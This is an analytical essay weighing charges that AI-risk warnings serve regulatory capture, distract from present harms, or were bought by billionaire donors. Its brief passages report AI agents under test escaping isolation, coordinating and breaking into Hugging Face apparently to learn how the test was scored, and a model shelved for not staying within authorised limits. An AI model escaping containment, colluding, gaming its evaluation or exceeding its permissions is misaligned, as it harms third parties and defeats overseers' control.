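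David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, repeated Andreessen's version of the charge on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media quotes the essay's description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and says that Clark wanted companies to be open about what they build and to listen to people's worries. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports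 that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas.

### Which laws the companies supported

The companies' actions on particular laws are better evidence than anything Clark or Sacks said about motives. The capture argument looks strongest in May 2023, when Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Licences are a well-known way to keep competitors out. Altman also said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects, though he could be expected to say this whether or not he meant it.

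*TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman toured the world calling for regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and many investors said it would harm start-ups. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

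In September 2025, two weeks before Sacks's post, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic had endorsed. OpenAI had asked him to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. The law's main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year. If those duties cost $10 million, the smallest company subject to all of them would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on them, and the start-up with $20 million would spend nothing.

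This law does very little to start-ups directly, which weakens Sacks's charge. He had a better point about the number of state laws, since a company that has to follow dozens of different ones needs a lot of lawyers. But state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, on subjects from deepfakes to insurance, and Anthropic was not behind most of them. It did fight a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have resolved the conflicts between state laws by removing most of those laws.

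A law that exempts start-ups can still hurt them indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and a large developer might stop releasing such models if it became liable for what strangers did with them. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, but it is much weaker against a law that mostly requires companies to publish their plans and report accidents.

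Anthropic could still gain something from such laws. It already published safety plans, so a duty to publish them adds little work for it and may add more for a less careful rival. But those rivals are mainly companies like Meta and xAI, which can probably handle the paperwork. OpenAI's leaders have also funded opponents of strict AI rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against such rules. By early October 2026 he had backed out of giving it another $25 million, as Shapira discussed on his podcast.

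### The reaction to Amodei's essay

In June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were far too slow to deal with AI. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 12 September he went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators and coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever anyone else did. Altman promised to match that, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, wrote "Dario is right".

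The Dossier argued that companies that had gotten ahead under open competition now planned to form a cartel. It said they wanted to "pull the ladder up behind them", and that high compliance costs would keep everyone else out. It reported that Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging for regulation and suggested that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse". It also reported that Jensen Huang dismissed the warnings as "made up".

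The word "cartel" has some basis in competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. An agreement on the pace of progress would fall under that ban unless a government supervised it. The Dossier also makes a fair point that evaluators would offer little reassurance if the companies could choose people who already agreed with them.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on how it works. If a government limited how capable any new model could be, companies behind the leaders could keep improving until they reached the limit, so Vance's suspicion would be hard to justify. His suspicion would be reasonable if the government instead required a licence to train a large model, because that rule would be much better for companies that already had one.

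The essay's opponents have interests too. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and Amodei has long wanted to stop the company from selling its best chips to China. The Dossier presents Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce as defenders of open models against the duopoly, but none of them is a small company trying to enter the market. So far the campaign has produced nothing like a cartel. On 29 September several large companies signed a commitment at the White House, which Robert Wright described on Shapira's podcast as the companies saying they will police themselves. The commitment may well suit them, but it doesn't keep competitors out of the market.

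### The break-in, the letter and the shelved model

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

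The incident makes a poor advertisement. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, so it did not choose the timing or the story. The incident also weakens the claim that warnings about AI are criti-hype, at least for warnings about agents that get out of control, because people outside the company confirmed what the agents had done. But OpenAI had assigned these agents to hacking, though not to hacking Hugging Face, and a break-in is far less serious than human extinction. Bender and Hanna can still say that the larger forecasts go well beyond the evidence.

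Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They said companies are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and an early count of signatures, which came to 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff.

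The letter makes it hard to believe that a few executives invented the alarm for customers, since the signatories included chief scientists and senior researchers at competing companies. It is weaker evidence than a resignation, because few employees of OpenAI or Anthropic can have risked their jobs by signing a letter that both companies endorsed and Amodei signed himself. It is also weak evidence against the capture argument, because people who own shares in the leading companies might want a way to slow the rest. About 96 per cent of the staff in that count had not signed, so the letter is a poor guide to what most people at these companies think.

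OpenAI has also done things that cost money. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

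A determined critic can call withholding a product marketing too, because it makes the product seem forbidden and exciting. Merchant comes close to treating both release and secrecy as marketing. He writes that OpenAI won admirers by keeping its early models secret, and also that a company with real fears would not release its models. If releasing a model and withholding it both count as publicity, neither choice could show that a company was worried.

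The reason a company gives for withholding a model is more useful for judging whether a warning is advertising. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, and first gave it to a few corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. That may have been the responsible choice, but the reason was also flattering, and the chosen customers got something their competitors couldn't buy. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was disobedience, which is unflattering because no customer wants it.

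The shelved model and the paused training therefore count against the idea that the companies are only pretending to worry. But they don't show that anyone at OpenAI fears extinction, because a company whose agents had just broken into another business would have reason to hold back an unreliable model even if it feared only lawsuits.

A company can also mean its warnings and still profit from them. Anthropic sells to businesses that want a careful supplier, and when Amodei says that AI is dangerous, he gives them a reason to choose the company that seems most worried about it. Even if he is sincere, legislators should check whom his proposed rules cover and what they would cost his competitors, as they should when any company proposes rules for its own industry.

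## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased software and surveillance, have argued for years that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. The charge applies even to those who sincerely fear extinction, though the people who make it often question motives too.

### The charge in its authors' words

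In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague that had criticised the race to build ever larger language models. Within days the four replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks came from longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". They listed these harms as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

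They agreed with some of the letter, such as its call for watermarks on synthetic media. But they wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. This is a good point even for readers who fear such minds. If a newspaper reports that an algorithm rejected a job applicant, readers can easily forget that one company sold the algorithm and another chose to use it.

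Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

In June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, repeated the charge. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal that the industry's letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

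Both of these reasons concern effects, but the editorial also compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, which suggests a deliberate trick. In a tweet that CJR, a magazine about the press, quoted that June, Bender wrote more bluntly that "AI bros" shout "Look a monster!" so that nobody notices their data theft, energy use, biased systems and pollution of the information ecosystem. She and Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

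The motive fits some of the people who talk about extinction much better than others. Sam Altman had a product to defend when he signed a statement about extinction in May 2023. But the pause letter asked companies like his to stop training larger models for six months, and anyone trying to protect those companies would be unlikely to request that.

### The argument, premise by premise

The charge has also appeared in academic journals, and Jecker (2024) and her co-authors made it in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. But most of it has come in interviews and opinion pieces, where nobody has to spell out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it as follows:

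1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

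The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and his colleagues doubt both. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the institute that organised the pause letter, so they aren't neutral, but most of their evidence is easy to check.

They cite a report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. That is probably right about 2023, but less so about the 2010s, when people worried about superintelligence helped found or finance several of today's leading companies. They also point out that many academics with nothing to sell signed the same statements as the executives. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, by playing risks down.

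Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting risks to regulators. The whistleblowers' accusation is weaker evidence, because a company can silence its staff and still try to steer public discussion towards the future.

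Their evidence on legislation is better. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the most capable models. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophes.

The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a frightening subject can crowd out the rest. The researchers accepted that talk of rogue superintelligence might instead draw policymakers towards AI safety in general, though they worried that it could backfire. Swoboda and his colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone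 worried about present harm might want a company to spend its money on removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

### Money, laws and summits

The study of present harms kept its funding and public profile after the spring of 2023, which suggests that talk of extinction did not badly damage it. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

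These figures rule out a collapse, but they are a weak test of distraction. ChatGPT raised public interest in everything about AI, so attention to bias would probably have risen anyway. The critics claim it would have risen further if fewer people had been talking about extinction, and nobody can observe that directly.

The critics' best institutional evidence is the international AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. More than 100 organisations and campaigners, including trade unions, had called the summit a missed opportunity in an open letter and complained that it shut out the people AI affects most. When the government first set out the summit's focus, it had said that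 it was not minimising other risks, but that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle them. Swoboda and his colleagues accept this reasoning and compare the summit to climate summits, where local air pollution gets less attention. The comparison is only partly convincing, because not all of AI's present harms are local; companies sell the same hiring software in dozens of countries.

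Still, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, would probably not have invited world leaders to a summit on hiring software. Without the alarm about extinction, the summit, including its one round table on rights, might not have happened.

The AI Safety Institute, which Britain set up around the summit, is a clearer case. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministry had openly chosen some risks over others, as the critics had predicted. But it cited national security and crime as its reasons, so talk of extinction may have had little to do with the choice. In America, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and both camps lost provisions they had wanted.

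### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, run from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

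The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

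Headlines about extinction alarmed people a little, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably lower worry about immediate harm, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first study, though the third gave only weak support for this. Every group in the third study, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought immediate harm more likely than existential harm.

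One result does look like distraction. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by luck. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against 0.05). In the third study, the same rating rose by 0.11, too little to distinguish from chance. The p-value for that rise implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the third study could have missed a small drop but probably not one as large as 0.42.

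These experiments are good tests of how a few headlines affect a reader's opinions. But participants could say they were very worried about everything, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. A minister who reads about extinction may remain just as concerned about biased software and still give the only free slot in the parliamentary timetable to something else. The experiments also measured reactions to a few minutes of reading, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that the study leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation.

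Hoes herself was fairly careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and said that Hoes had checked the claim of distraction and it "simply is not true". The post also complained that she had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" in a tweet, but pointed out that this made it unlikely she was biased towards her result.

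### Price's reply to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price thought Nature had made a basic mistake about risk. He had previously directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, so he had an interest in the subject too. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial within a month in *Nature and the Machines*, and Nature later printed a letter from them. Price (2024) developed the argument alone in *Big bang, low bar*.

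Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them after NASA officials reacted with scorn. Price argues that with so many lives at risk, the people who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe. Likewise, he argues, the burden of proof is on those who want to set aside the risk of extinction. *Nature* had no comparable expertise on its side when it dismissed the concerns of scientists like Stuart Russell as "fearmongering narratives".

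An obvious objection is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price calls this reasonable, but says it doesn't apply when experts' probabilities are far from tiny. He has some support from outside the AI safety community. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent.

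Price's principle shows that Nature should not have dismissed the risk, but it doesn't settle how much attention the risk deserves. As a rough guide to acceptable risk, Price suggests aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, far fewer than die on the roads every day. That would justify some research but hardly a summit. A 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. So the argument about priorities depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which critics who make the charge of distraction usually take for granted.

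Some critics did address priorities directly. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It said that industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they thought their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone. It suggested that most signatories of the extinction statement did not believe this, and recommended institutions that reduce existing risks while preparing for new ones. Price also wants both, and calls the polarisation between the camps "wholly unnecessary".

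### Attempts to work together

Attempts to link present harms with extinction risk predate the quarrel of 2023. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse. In August 2023 the safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME*, that worrying about doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harm.

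Most safety and ethics researchers have continued to work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The links between the two fields depended on a handful of people.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to sort 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treated the other field. The model classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged, 59 papers as attempts to bridge the gap and only 32 as attacks. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, and safety papers were more likely to bridge the gap. A paper could count as disengaged just by never mentioning the other field, which is normal in specialised research, so the 95.4 per cent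 figure overstates the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still think both sides lose by working apart on shared problems, such as explaining why a model gave a particular answer. They see the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a hopeful sign.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is another shared problem. Agents escaped a test and hacked a company, which is a present harm of a kind that safety researchers had predicted. The point that "Stochastic Parrots" makes about responsibility also applies, since OpenAI built the agents and set them to work on hacking.

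In politics the two camps have sometimes taken the same side without settling their argument. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which was mainly worried about digital copies of its members, and the National Organization for Women both urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. In 2025, AI safety campaigners, civil rights groups, artists and child protection groups all opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposing the ban was easier than agreeing on a law, because each group only had to want some state to be free to act on its own concern.

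## The charge that billionaires bought the alarm

Much of the money for work on catastrophic risk from AI comes from a handful of very rich people. It pays for research, advisers in Congress, journalists and campaigners, and some critics conclude that the donors manufactured the alarm. These critics claim that the money exists, that somebody hid it, and that it made people believe AI is dangerous. Nobody seriously disputes that the money exists. Whether anyone hid it varies by organisation. The claim that it created the belief would matter most if it were true, but it has the least evidence.

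### Sam Bankman-Fried's money

For most of 2022 the community's most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was a student when the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of EA, persuaded him that he could do a lot of good by earning a fortune and giving it away. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million by the end of June. Only part of this, probably tens of millions, was for AI safety. FTX gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Bankman-Fried also put about $500 million into Anthropic, but this was an investment, and the people who wound up FTX later sold the shares for more than twice that.

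Sam Bankman-Fried had been using FTX customers' deposits as if they were his own. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

*TIME* reported in March 2023 that several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Colleagues at his trading firm had quit in 2018 after a quarrel over how he ran it. They warned people in EA that he was untrustworthy, ignored basic financial controls and had relationships with subordinates. A law firm that the charity hired found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. That finding is believable, since FTX didn't exist when his colleagues quit. But the leaders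 had heard enough to have doubts about letting him become the movement's public face.

Critics had said for years, correctly, that EA depended too much on a few billionaires and asked too little about how they got rich. They had also warned that people who care only about expected results will take terrible risks. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one, and Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so someone who looks only at expected value never stops, even though the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about 0.1 per cent. All this was a good reason to look harder at the movement's other donors, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

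### The fellows in Congress

Politico made this charge in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a small non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Senate majority leader's three main lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

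Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, much less than it gave think tanks. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million ahead of the center's launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. In the spring of 2023, it gave over $15 million to RAND, which advises the government on defence and other policy.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows might draft laws in which their funder had a stake. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, but his foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well, so Stretton's objection was reasonable.

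Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals, did not test applicants for belief in long-term risk and did not direct anyone to a particular office. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed "ideological diversity". A 1970 law allows such arrangements, and other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress relied on these fellows because it had too few technical experts of its own.

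Other outlets made the story sound more sinister as they repeated it. Politico had called Horizon "little-known" and quoted the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said the influence was "all kind of hidden". Four days later Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Daily Caller News Foundation described the grant-maker as "left-wing billionaire-backed", a complaint Politico had not made.

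Most of this was done openly, not "covertly." Horizon listed its fellows on its website, where Politico found many of them, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* stated the foundation's role and the size of its grant in a question to Horizon. Still, someone who met a fellow in a senator's office would not have known who paid the fellow's salary. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that using an intermediary suggested an attempt to hide the source of the money.

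At least one person in the network, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott, did want privacy. He said he had shared a plan for licensing AI developers with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients of an email to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan was not yet final.

### How a funding map is made

Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who had told reporters to beware of overconfident critics, has done more than anyone to add up the money. One of her articles is titled "Effective Altruism Funded the 'AI Existential Risk' Ecosystem with Half a Billion Dollars". In a later post, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she said that two summaries of public data, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had left out $665 million at the Future of Life Institute. She added it to both and arrived at "over $1 Billion".

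The $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. Adding it to other organisations' grants mixes money that people have spent with money that one institute has received and may still hold. A total that includes both the gift and the institute's grants from it counts the same dollars twice.

To make a funding map, a researcher lists the organisations that work on a subject, looks up their donors in grant databases and tax filings, and draws a line for each grant. Weiss-Blatt's newsletter used a ready-made list, *Map of AI Safety v2*, as a reader pointed out in a comment on it. Members of the community had made that map as a directory in 16 categories. An organisation can get into such a directory just by working on AI safety, but redrawing it with a billionaire in the middle makes every organisation listed appear to work for him.

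The lines usually don't show the size of a grant. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, lists the donors to the center, a non-profit that trains and pays reporters. Coefficient Giving has given it $23.1 million, and a couple, Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman, have given it $10,543. Both would appear as identical lines on an unweighted map, although Coefficient Giving gave about 2,200 times as much. The center might not survive without Coefficient Giving's money, but losing the couple's would hardly affect it.

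A line on a funding map doesn't show that the donor got anything in return. OpenAI would appear on any map of Moskovitz's network because Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in 2017. But Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company by the time Politico wrote about it, and OpenAI's president has since helped pay for a campaign against the sort of rules that many of Moskovitz's grantees want. A better map would show how much of each organisation's budget came from each donor, and whether the organisation held its views before the money arrived.

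### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks took Weiss-Blatt's research much further in November 2025, while he was Trump's adviser on AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by donors such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. His evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, a difference he attributed to "propaganda money". But China and America also differ in their economies, their press and how freely people answer questions, so the poll can't show what effect the money had.

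If donors had created the public's fear of AI, we would expect people to fear mainly the risks those donors pay others to warn about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, quotes her as writing that stories about human extinction "failed to resonate with the public". She can consistently believe that donors paid for a campaign and that it failed, but if it did fail, Sacks can't use her figures to explain why Americans dislike AI.

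The timing also weakens Sacks's charge. Bankman-Fried's fund disappeared in November 2022, and public alarm about AI reached a new high over the next six months. The release of ChatGPT, also in November 2022, explains that alarm much better than grants do.

The money has probably had more effect on specialists and officials. The Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously, and that the spending supplied staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the government. Without the grants, fewer people would work on the subject and fewer senators would have heard of it. Some people who took a job because a grant was available may have come to believe afterwards that the work was important. But the people most likely to apply were already worried, and scientists like Geoffrey Hinton and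 Stuart Russell had made their careers before the money arrived.

Even when funding explains why people study a danger, it doesn't explain what they find. The American Cancer Society, which raised funds by warning people about cancer, paid for one of the first large studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. The study might not have happened without the society's money, but that money didn't cause the smokers' earlier deaths. Adelstein similarly said that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

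### Humans First

In the spring of 2026 critics aimed the charge at a more promising target, Humans First, a campaign group that had begun as a project of the Center for AI Safety. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives a detailed history of the group and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. In January two of the center's staff, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California, and the center lent it money to get started. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. In April it became a purely conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

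The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the group a "censorship vehicle" that the left had disguised for conservatives. The Dossier later boasted that a post by Sacks about the article had over 21 million views, and that Elon Musk had found the information "troubling". The newsletter's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also has a side in the argument. He works as a policy adviser for Innovation Council Action, and Transformer counts him among the accelerationists.

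The charge of astroturfing fits the early Humans First fairly well. It was an organised and funded campaign that called itself a movement of everyday people, and according to The Dossier, its website did not mention the founders' jobs at the Center for AI Safety. NBC confirmed that the center had "incubated" the group. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that she did not know Moskovitz, that Humans First had taken no money from him, and that he had not given to the center for several years. But she later told Transformer that the group had not repaid the center's loan, and declined to say how large the loan was. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so Moskovitz's money may well have reached Humans First indirectly.

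The charge applies less clearly to the protesters. Humans First co-hosted a demonstration against a data centre in New Jersey, where Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people in rain and wildfire smoke. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who had issues with both parties. Those the reporter spoke to knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and one local organiser learned only that day who Kremer was. When the group posted pictures of its protesters, a Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that AI had generated the people in them.

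Joe Allen, who helped found the group, doesn't fit the theory either. He had covered AI for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, objects to transhumanism on religious grounds, and has never been convinced that AI will ruin everyone. The Dossier concedes, in discussing Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them". That is probably true, and if so, the donors did not create the belief.

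If Humans First was meant to give the safety movement a way into the White House, it has not worked so far. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source as saying that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence" there.

### Reporters on a grant

The claim that effective altruists have bought the press is based on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Its *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, and past hosts include CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*. In May 2026 the *New York Post* put the number of embedded journalists at 80. A blog copy of the article, Awesome Capital's *Cult-like effective altruism spreads* (2026), also reports that critics of EA told the newspaper it was a "smug nerd clique". If the 80 includes everyone who has passed through the programme since it began in 2022, far fewer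 would be in newsrooms at any one time.

Tarbell's funding is concentrated. Manifund's database records almost $26 million in grants to it from 11 funders, but 89 per cent came from Coefficient Giving and 8 per cent from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who has long funded work on AI risk. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists some funders with no obvious link to EA, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but the smaller donors together supplied only about 3 per cent.

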